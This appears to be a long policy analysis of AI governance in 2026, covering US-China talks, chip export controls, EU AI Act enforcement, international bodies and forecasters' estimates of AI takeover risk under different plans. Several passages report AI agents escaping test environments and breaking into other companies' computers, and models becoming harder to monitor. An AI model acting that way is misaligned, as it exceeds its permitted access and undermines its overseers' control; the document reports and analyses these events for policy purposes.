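### What an enforceable limit would need

The incident channel is the most developed part of the talks, but even that needs several decisions before it can work. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job.

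The specialists also suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since it did little damage. Triolo's threshold would be more useful against misalignment, because it would produce a warning before the harm occurred. It would also require each country to tell its main rival more about what its models can do.

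A limit on training would need much more than a channel between the two governments. The table lists what each would have to know or accept, and whether the two had publicly addressed it.

| Requirement | Why a limit needs it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of a serious incident | Each side must know when to warn the other | The governments agreed on a channel but had published no definition |
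| Incident reports from companies | A government cannot pass on what its own companies conceal | California requires some reports; Congress has passed no such duty |
| Common tests for dangerous models | The two sides must be able to recognize the same danger | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| A shared threshold for stopping | Otherwise each side decides for itself when the limit applies | No public sign of talks |
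| A count of advanced chips | Undeclared chips could train an undeclared model | No public sign of talks; the US is tightening its own tracking |
| Inspectors or monitoring devices | Each side must be able to catch the other cheating | No public sign of talks |
| An agreed response to cheating | A limit without consequences invites a race in secret | No public sign of talks |

The governments could be discussing some of the last four items privately, but outside specialists did not seem to expect it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, and Melanie Sisson of Brookings expected no major breakthrough in November.

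Sharing test methods would be a good start. If both governments tested models in the same way, they could later write a threshold into a treaty and mean the same thing by it. Sharing methods would also be less politically risky than inspection, because neither government would have to let foreigners into its data centers. It would still not meet the hardest demands of Plan A.

### How far ahead the United States is

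Plan B requires a long lead over China, but not China's consent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability score, then measures how long Chinese models take to match a score after an American model reaches it.

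The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in December 2025 that the best open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Most of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese by then, so this roughly supports Epoch's estimate, but the comparison would miss a Chinese company that kept its best model closed.

Plan B requires one to three years, so an average lead of seven months is a little over half of its minimum and less than a fifth of its maximum. If a law slowed every American developer by two months, as in Lifland's C+, China would probably still be behind afterward. A two-year slowdown would also need some way to hold China back.

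The real American lead could be longer than these figures. Benchmarks compare released models, and American companies had unreleased ones in 2026, including Mythos while Anthropic held it back. Developers can also train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally capable at other tasks. Some Chinese progress may depend on distillation from American models, in which case a pause in the United States would slow China too.

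The useful time may also be less than seven months, because a rival that already knows an approach works can copy it faster than the leader could discover it, and successful espionage could erase most of the gap in a day. Both estimates were about a year old by December 2026, and progress had sped up since. Later judgments are less exact. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

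### How chip exports change the lead

Limiting China's supply of advanced chips is the main peaceful way to lengthen the US lead in AI. A developer with fewer chips needs more time for the same training run, can run fewer experiments and has less computing power left for customers. The Trump administration has both loosened and tightened export controls on these chips within one year.

In December 2025, the US government opened sales of the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese buyers. By May it had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau and colleagues. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The licensed total was almost nine times the number of chips OpenAI used for its largest training run, although Chinese buyers would have divided them among many companies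 and uses.

No H200 chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted shipments, so the decision to allow their sale to China has probably done little to shorten the American lead. Bessent attributed the lack of sales to "a paucity of orders" from Chinese companies that were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind in doing so. If he is right, China made a real sacrifice for national advantage, accepting slower progress in AI to become independent of American suppliers.

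Trump argues that if the US doesn't sell chips to China, China will make its own. "You have to understand, China makes chips too," he told reporters on November 20. Selling could keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and weaken Nvidia's Chinese rivals. But that benefit would come over years, as Chinese chipmakers lost sales, while extra H200s could speed up Chinese training within months. The early speedup matters more for a plan that needs the longest possible lead in the late 2020s.

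The administration moved in the other direction on November 16, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at a loophole in its export controls that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that the rule requires licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. Chinese customers might therefore rent from a data center in a country not on the list, or from a US company that doesn't check who is behind an account.

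The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, but the meeting went ahead, with embraces and a promise to cooperate on AI. The administration had still been cautious about risking the relationship. When reporters asked Trump about divisions among his officials over how hard to press Beijing, he answered that you would not want to "insult China just before you get there".

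US controls on AI chip exports to China loosened during 2025. In April, the Trump administration began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but in July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licenses would be granted. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. These decisions suggest that the administration was willing to relax the controls for commercial reasons.

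Congress may take some of these decisions away from the president. Members of both parties want to add chip controls drawn from four separate bills to the annual defense bill, and Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both support adding some restrictions. The most far-reaching proposal is the updated AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring a way to check where exported chips are. The defense bill's final text was still unsettled in early December.

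A permanent ban would serve Plan B better than Trump's approach. According to Head Topics, he has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell, a more powerful Nvidia chip, in two or three years, after newer designs overtake it. But a ban could make Plan A harder. Access to chips is one of the few things China wants that the United States could trade for inspections, and a president would have to persuade Congress to change the law before offering it. Location checks would help with either plan, because an agreement to count chips would need much the same technology. Nvidia has already said it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

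Even a hardware lead of two or three years would not give the United States the same lead in models, because a Chinese developer could use a larger number of older chips or find more efficient methods. The administration also seems unlikely to use a longer lead for safety, since Bessent argued in November that American companies should keep their technological lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

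### Whether rivals can agree on limits

McGuire said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. Two countries that each hope to lead in AI will hesitate to reveal how they develop it or to accept a pause that might favor the other. The Shenzhen meeting fits his view fairly well, since it added an understanding on military AI and a promise of guardrails but no way to check either.

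Cold War history suggests that rivalry alone does not prevent an agreement. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors, where Soviet ships were delivering supplies. Less than three weeks later, in Moscow, he signed limits on both countries' nuclear missiles. Both governments judged an unlimited arms race more dangerous than a treaty with an opponent they distrusted.

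The same history shows how much agreements depend on verification. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and agreed to ban most nuclear tests less than two months later. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on inspections. The 1972 limits covered missile launchers, which satellites could count. The two countries began extensive inspections inside each other's missile facilities only after signing a treaty in 1987, 24 years after the hotline.

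An AI agreement would reverse this order. Satellites can find a large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. Washington and Beijing would therefore need monitoring devices or inspectors for their first serious limit, whereas Washington and Moscow could put them off for decades. If Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research is right, the two governments have about two years to arrange this.

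The imbalance in AI between the two countries is another obstacle. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed international control with inspections. The Soviet Union refused an arrangement that would have kept it behind, then accepted limits after it had roughly caught up. China may likewise prefer to close the gap before agreeing to a freeze, and an American government with a growing lead may see no reason to offer one. A deal would be easiest while both sides expected to stay close for some time, as a gap of seven months roughly implies.

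China's past conduct also raises doubts that it would use an incident channel in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. AI incidents may develop faster than either dispute did, so a channel that China closes whenever relations worsen would be unavailable when it was most needed. Triolo thought an AI channel could survive periods of tension, but only if both sides protected the sensitive information shared through it.

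For now the arrangement depends heavily on Trump and Xi. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem," according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *AI 2040* places its deal in 2029, so it would probably fall to Trump's successor. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Publishing a definition of an incident, or setting a date for technical staff to compare their tests, would require little of either government and would be more than they had produced so far.

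## Europe, the United Kingdom and international bodies

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the European Union's executive, has been able to order a developer to take a dangerous AI model off the European market. The US Congress has only debated such a power. Britain, the United Nations and a series of international summits have also taken up AI safety, but with much weaker powers. If the United States and China will not slow AI down, these are the main bodies that might try.

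### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission expects developers to address dangers that include loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. President Trump's June order, by comparison, covers only models that are good at hacking.

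A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a company may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Companies' own safety frameworks contain similar halt clauses, but under the code a regulator can now challenge the company's judgment.

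That regulator is the Commission's AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) explained that the office can evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion, 500 times the largest penalty for a single violation in New York or Illinois. An implementing regulation, in force since August 10, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A scientific panel can also prompt the Commission to act by issuing an alert about a model, which requires a simple majority vote.

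The AI Office is small for this job. Before its new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe. The Commission then added 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission has asked AI developers for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but Mätzler represents developers in their dealings with the Commission's AI Office and is probably better placed to know. The office titled the document "Simple request for information", but answering is mandatory, and the Act allows fines for developers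 that fail to answer or give misleading answers.

One set of requests covered how companies secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models already on sale. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reported that, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, this set went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese developers. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 recipients according to Virkkunen and more than 30 according to Mondaq.

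The summer's break-ins by AI agents made the safety requests more urgent. On September 11 a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On October 9 it convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control, self-improving AI, and whether people can still monitor new models.

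On November 6 the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models caused them, which ones affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that by then every company had answered the August safety requests and the office was still studying the replies.

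Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. This is a poor result for a law that requires companies to report serious incidents. Commission officials did say that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the best-known incidents before disclosing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen explained the gaps by saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. In that case, heavier fines for failing to report would help only if they led companies to monitor their agents better.

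In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen called information requests the first step and formal investigations a possible next one, although some press reports describe these exchanges as an investigation. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation, restriction or fine involving any frontier model under the Act.

### Whether the law covers a model in testing

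The EU's AI Act may not cover the incidents, because the agents broke out during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape a testing environment. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers testing.

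The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Commission can reply that some of the models involved were already on sale, and that under its guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run. It could also argue that an agent inside another company's computers is no longer in a test. That seems reasonable, but no court has ruled on it.

The answer matters most for models that companies never sell. According to the Act's preamble, a model used only for internal processes generally does not count as being on the market, unless it is essential to a product or affects people's rights. A company could therefore use its most dangerous model to build the next one and argue that European law does not apply until it sells something. Plans C and D are mainly about this period of internal use.

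### What the Omnibus delayed

The Commission gained these powers just as the EU was relaxing other parts of the Act. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026 and postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Most of these rules will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that technical standards were late and that countries had been slow to set up national authorities.

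The Omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, including those for the most capable ones, and did not delay the Commission's power to enforce them. It also added a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on December 2. The delay is therefore evidence that European governments will make concessions over what regulation costs ordinary businesses. It is only weak evidence about frontier AI, since delaying the rules for hiring software, for example, does not make a misaligned model more likely to escape.

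### Britain tests models but has no law

The United Kingdom founded the first government institute for testing frontier models in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff often test models before release, which gives the British government technical knowledge that few other governments have. But companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot delay the release of a model that fails its tests.

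The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The government had still not introduced a bill by September 2026, and its AI update that month did not list one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

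The British Parliament could do more about AI safety than most legislatures because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But Google owns the company and could move sensitive work abroad. A strict British law might slow one of the leading developers for a while, and its American rivals would gain.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named problems controlling it as a cause. More participants attended later summits, but they said less about this danger.

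Companies made the strongest promises of the summit series at Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Most of the leading American developers published a framework, though some other signatories did not. Anthropic signed the promise to stop, but in February 2026 it withdrew the similar pledge in its own policy. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without timely information about safety tests.

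Governments at Seoul also promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit produced none. Its statement praised the earlier summits and addressed access, jobs and energy use, but did not mention loss of control. The United States and Britain refused to sign it. Vice President Vance told the summit that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain, by contrast, said the text did too little on global governance and national security.

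The United States did sign the declaration at New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than 80 others. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, treated safety mainly as a way to build trust in AI, and again did not mention loss of control. An international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, is one Bletchley project that has lasted. Its second edition, published the same month, does discuss loss of control. The summits have therefore done better at producing evidence than at getting governments to act on it.

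### The United Nations and the G7

The UN has created two bodies for AI. The General Assembly established an independent scientific panel of 40 experts in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel summarizes research on civilian AI and may not prescribe policy. The other body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and civil society meet. Its first session was due in July 2026, and the co-chairs invited written submissions beforehand (Davies, 2026, *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

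Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who also counted the concerned members of Congress, searched the 1,534 submissions for exact words and phrases and found that fewer than 1 percent dealt with existential risk. He read the submissions flagged as mentioning AI that pursues its own goals, and only about ten of them discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. A reader pointed out that about 7 percent of all the submissions, a little over 100, raised some kind of concern about loss of control, and Segerie accepted the correction.

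Searching for exact phrases can miss writers who describe the danger in other words and count those who mention it only to dismiss it. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, for example, asked for "no nonsense about how AI itself is an existential threat". Segerie read the flagged texts, so he could exclude such dismissals but could not find the submissions the search had missed. Even the 7 percent is low for people who care enough about AI governance to write to the UN. Segerie attributes part of the silence to self-censorship, because some groups that privately fear catastrophe leave it out to seem respectable. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", limits that AI must not cross, which might give these groups something to agree on.

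On September 23, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers. The Council can impose binding obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The G7 has made less progress on loss of control. Segerie reported in mid-2026 that child safety had been the main AI risk on the group's agenda, and that its latest ministerial declaration included cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons but not loss of control. That declaration came before the Hugging Face breach, so the next one will be a better test of whether the G7 will address loss of control.

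### Could any of them impose a slowdown alone?

European leaders now say they want a slowdown. In September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). At a meeting on December 1, several EU ministers asked for a global agreement, and Hungary had already proposed mandatory independent evaluators inside frontier developers (Newsbomb, *Politico για Anthropic*). But at the same meeting, Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers (UA.News, *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). Europe has few frontier developers of its own, so it would lose much less from a slowdown than the United States would. As with China, this makes its support for a slowdown weaker evidence of political will.

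| Body | Strongest power over a frontier developer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Withdraw a model from the EU market; fine the developer | Training and internal use take place elsewhere |
| UK government | Pass a law binding companies in Britain | No bill; most frontier developers are American |
| AI summits | Publish voluntary commitments | No enforcement |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Publish evidence and hold discussions | No power over companies |
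| UN Security Council | Impose binding obligations on states | American and Chinese vetoes |
| G7 | Coordinate the policies of its members | Needs American agreement; excludes China |

Only the Commission could act against a developer soon. If it withdrew a model from the EU market of about 450 million people, the developer would lose sales and investors would notice. A company that did not want to maintain separate versions might adopt European safeguards everywhere. American companies also know that the Commission is willing to penalize them. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different law, etailment reported.

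But a company could also withhold a frontier model from the EU, lose the revenue, and keep training the next model in the United States. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty and released them elsewhere. To slow training, the Commission would have to make European sales depend on how a company develops models it has not yet sold, which would require the broadest plausible reading of the Act. Trump already resents European fines on American companies and would probably retaliate.

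Europe has more leverage through hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and withholding them would slow the growth of computing power everywhere, though only after some years. The machines depend on American parts, so the United States could retaliate directly. Withholding them would therefore mean a far more serious confrontation than any European government has sought over AI.

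Without American or Chinese help, Europe and international bodies are therefore unlikely to produce the two-month slowdown that Lifland requires for C+. Europe is more likely to delay releases and make companies reveal more about their models, which would help the safety teams in Plan D. It could also contribute to a wider agreement. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and an open letter described by Uuk asks EU leaders to support it and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, including how much computing power they use. A US–China agreement would need the same capacity. The letter also asks the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. A first compulsory evaluation of an American model would show whether the Commission will risk a dispute with the US government over AI safety.

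## The probabilities that plan authors give to each tier

Five of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*, the July 2026 scenario, estimated how likely each plan is. According to Hamamoto, all five thought Plan D, a race at nearly full speed, was the most likely, with estimates from 25 to 50 percent. Their estimates for Plan A, which they recommend, ranged from 3 to 15 percent.

The authors' odds are personal judgments. Unlike questions on a forecasting platform, they have no resolution rule, which states in advance what would count as the event and by what date so that forecasts can be scored afterward. Lifland's thresholds come closest to one, but to apply the Plan C threshold, a judge would still have to know how fast the leading company would otherwise have gone.

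### What would have to happen for Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario "plausible enough to aim for". In it, a 2029 deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is unlikely partly because many things have to go right.

The scenario assumes that an American president wants the deal. China must also accept it, and the two governments must then find the chips. Companies that own as much computing power as 10,000 H100 chips, worth about $100 million, declare their holdings first. Within a year, the governments account for every company with more than 0.001 percent of the world's computing power. About 1 percent of sales remain untraced. Satellite images help locate half of that, and both governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who declares the rest. Astral Codex Ten assumes that 1.5 percent stays hidden and reports the scenario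 authors' calculation that a cheating government would need more than ten years to turn it into a decisive advantage.

The deal also has to last while the world builds many more data centers. If it collapsed in 2035, the new race would be faster than the one it had stopped. The proposed remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would move to seize the other's data centers, and the owner would destroy them first. 80,000 Hours describes another option, kill switches that the rival controls. Even with these precautions, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes the collapse of the deal as a bigger and more underrated risk than a secret project.

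This would require extraordinary political will, since American companies would have to put some of their most valuable hardware next to China. In the scenario, enormous economic growth makes such sacrifices easier. The US economy grows by about 50 percent in 2032, and every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 that year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that there is a realistic scenario with such growth "that isn't really science fantasy". If he is right, governments would have much less to offer the people and countries whose consent they need.

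80,000 Hours gives the authors' odds for Plan A as 5 to 20 percent instead of 3 to 15, probably because the higher range also covers "something like it". *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, is fairly hopeful. It argues that the case against an AI deal is not obviously stronger than the case against a nuclear deal was in the late 1940s, and that the American proposal of that time "wasn't hopelessly far from working". But the first limits on missiles came 26 years after that proposal, a wait the review calls "grounds for concern", and *AI 2040* allows about three years.

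### Adding up the risk

Lifland estimated the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI under each plan if someone attempts it from early 2029. His figures range from 25 percent under Plan D to 72 percent under Plan A. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives the risk of takeover. The overall risk is the sum, over all the plans, of each plan's probability times the risk within it:

overall risk = Σ (probability of the plan × takeover risk under the plan)

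The calculation needs a single probability for each plan. For Plan D, the table uses 33 percent, the average of the five authors' estimates. For each of the other plans, it uses the middle of the authors' range.

| Plan | Authors' odds | Probability used | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 3–15% | 9% | 28% | 2.5 points |
| B: sabotage of China | 8–15% | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8 points |
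| C+: domestic regulation | 8–25% | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1 points |
| C: leading company uses its lead | 10–20% | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| D: race | 25–50% | 33% | 75% | 24.8 points |

These five plans account for 85 percent of the probability and contribute about 51 percentage points of risk. The remaining 15 percent covers every other outcome, including an indefinite halt. Those outcomes would add about 4 points if they were as safe as Plan A and about 11 if they were as dangerous as Plan D, for a total risk of 55 to 62 percent. This estimate combines several people's views, so it may not match any one person's.

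Avoiding an AI takeover doesn't guarantee a good result. Lifland gives a "great future" a 42 percent chance under Plan A and a 10 percent chance under Plan D. Under Plan A, another 30 percent covers outcomes in which misaligned AI doesn't take over but the future still falls short, for example because a few people hold too much power.

The calculation also assumes that the risk under a plan is the same whatever causes governments to adopt it. But governments might be most likely to adopt Plan A after a frightening incident, which could be a sign that AI is more dangerous than Lifland assumed. By Kokotajlo's timeline, a plan that starts in early 2029 has an even chance of starting too late to control the full automation of AI research.

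### What a change in political will is worth

In October 2025, Greenblatt put the takeover risk at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 under Plan D and 75 under Plan E. We can use these figures to calculate how a change in political will would affect the overall risk, whatever the probability of each tier. If ten percentage points of probability move from one tier to another, the overall risk changes by a tenth of the difference between their risks. A move from D to A would lower it by 0.10 × (45 − 7), or 3.8 percentage points.

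Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a think tank director, reported that Greenblatt's estimate for *AI 2040* was about 19 percent under Plan A and still about 45 percent under Plan D.

| Estimate | Risk under D | Risk under A | Overall risk avoided by moving ten points from D to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | 45% | 7% | 3.8 points |
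| Greenblatt, July 2026 | 45% | 19% | 2.6 points |
| Lifland, July 2026 | 75% | 28% | 4.7 points |

Greenblatt once estimated that moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 84 percent, but he now estimates 58 percent. He may not have changed his mind as much as the figures suggest, because Segerie notes that the larger reduction requires a nearly ideal Plan A. The newer figure is more useful for judging political will, since a deal that two reluctant governments barely accept is unlikely to be ideal.

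Moving ten points from D to C would avoid less risk, 1.5 points on Lifland's figures and about 2 on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo puts the risk at 90 percent under D and roughly 70 percent under C. Greenblatt's estimate of about 20 percent for the scenario's Plan C would give 2.5 points, but it would also make Plan C almost as safe as Plan A, which is probably not his view. His estimate for C applies to one particular scenario, whereas his estimate for A seems to allow for governments carrying out the plan badly.

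On the October figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan D would reduce the overall risk by 3 points, nearly as much as moving them from D to A. The shift from E to D would also take much less political will, since a company would only have to give a small team some computing power and a mandate. This fits Greenblatt's advice to concentrate on Plans C and D.

### Which tier to prepare for

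The probability of each tier matters more when researchers decide which circumstances to prepare for. If they found a way to cut the risk under Plan D by ten percentage points, the overall risk would fall by 2.5 to 5 points, given the authors' odds for D. The same improvement to Plan A would reduce it by only 0.3 to 1.5 points, because Plan A is much less likely to happen.

*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends planning in roughly this way, starting with the most likely broad scenarios. It praises a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers what would have to go right in each of four scenarios. Barnett and Scher prefer the one they call "Off Switch and Halt", which the post says depends on the fewest conditions. But a strategy with few conditions can still be improbable if it requires governments to agree to stop.

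A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement gave the opposite advice, arguing that the situation is so dire that people should mainly prepare for unlikely worlds in which enough political will suddenly appears. The commenter put the chance of extinction, or of losing any real control over the future, at 98 percent if the leading companies continue roughly as they have. The advice makes sense at that level of risk, because hardly any work done during a race would help. It is much less convincing if Greenblatt is right that humans would avoid takeover in more than half of such races.

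### Similar odds, very different risks

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt agree far more about politics than about the risk of AI takeover. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30 percent chance and Greenblatt gives it 28 percent. But Kokotajlo thinks the race in Plan D would end in takeover 90 percent of the time, and Greenblatt thinks 45 percent. Plan D therefore contributes 27 percentage points to Kokotajlo's overall risk estimate and about 13 to Greenblatt's. Nearly all of this difference comes from their views on how hard it is to control and align AI, so better political evidence would do little to narrow it.

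Their agreement about politics is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately, because the five spent much of a year working on the same scenario and discussed the question at length. They also did not agree completely, since Larsen gave Plan D 50 percent.

The plan authors have good records as forecasters. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI in 2025, and that Kokotajlo's earlier forecast for 2026 closely resembles what happened. But skill at predicting AI progress may not carry over to predicting whether a president will propose a treaty. The authors have made at least one successful political forecast, since Astral Codex Ten credits AI 2027 with predicting something like the fight over Fable.

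### Where one tier ends and another begins

The odds also depend on where the authors draw the lines between tiers. Lifland counts a one-month slowdown at the leading company as Plan C. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes a more responsible company, whose leaders will take "very costly actions" such as slowing down for several months. A five-week pause followed by a return to full speed would meet Lifland's test for Plan C but fall short of the roadmap distillation's description.

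Changing a tier's definition can distort the calculation of overall risk. If a forecaster relaxed the definition of Plan C and moved ten percentage points into it from Plan D, the overall risk calculated from Lifland's figures would fall by 1.5 points, although nothing in the world had changed. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to raise the risk estimate for Plan C, because it would now include less careful companies.

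The length of a slowdown may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the amount of relevant safety work, and how much developers can give up for safety, matter more. The tiers would rank a company that paused for three months and assigned hardly anyone to safety above one that never paused but gave a quarter of its computing power to safety research, even though the second company might achieve more.

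The same world could also pass through several tiers. In August the AI Futures Project suggested that governments might start with domestic regulation and extend it to other countries later, the reverse of the order in its scenario. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on September 30 that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10 percent would significantly slow the race. A law requiring that cut would probably count as C+. If China then adopted the same limit and let inspectors verify it, the law would become the first step of Plan A. A forecaster who assigns one probability to each tier therefore has to specify a date or a stage of AI development.

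### Can people raise political will?

Segerie objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as fixed, when people could work to increase it. The objection is only partly fair, because the main task under Plan E is to create political will. Greenblatt's risk estimates can also be used to calculate the benefit of raising it, though they don't show how hard that would be.

If a campaign moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall risk would fall by about 0.26 points on Greenblatt's current figures and 0.47 on Lifland's. Research that made Plan D one point safer would reduce the overall risk by 0.25 to 0.5 points. Since the two effects are about the same size, the choice between them depends on which is easier to achieve.

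Segerie thinks that persuading officials is easier than most of the field assumes, because so few people try. He cites an estimate that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In Canada, he reports, one employee of the advocacy group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted a series of hearings. A treaty would take much more than hearings, and Segerie acknowledges that persuasion is slow. In a study of ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods, attitudes shifted by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

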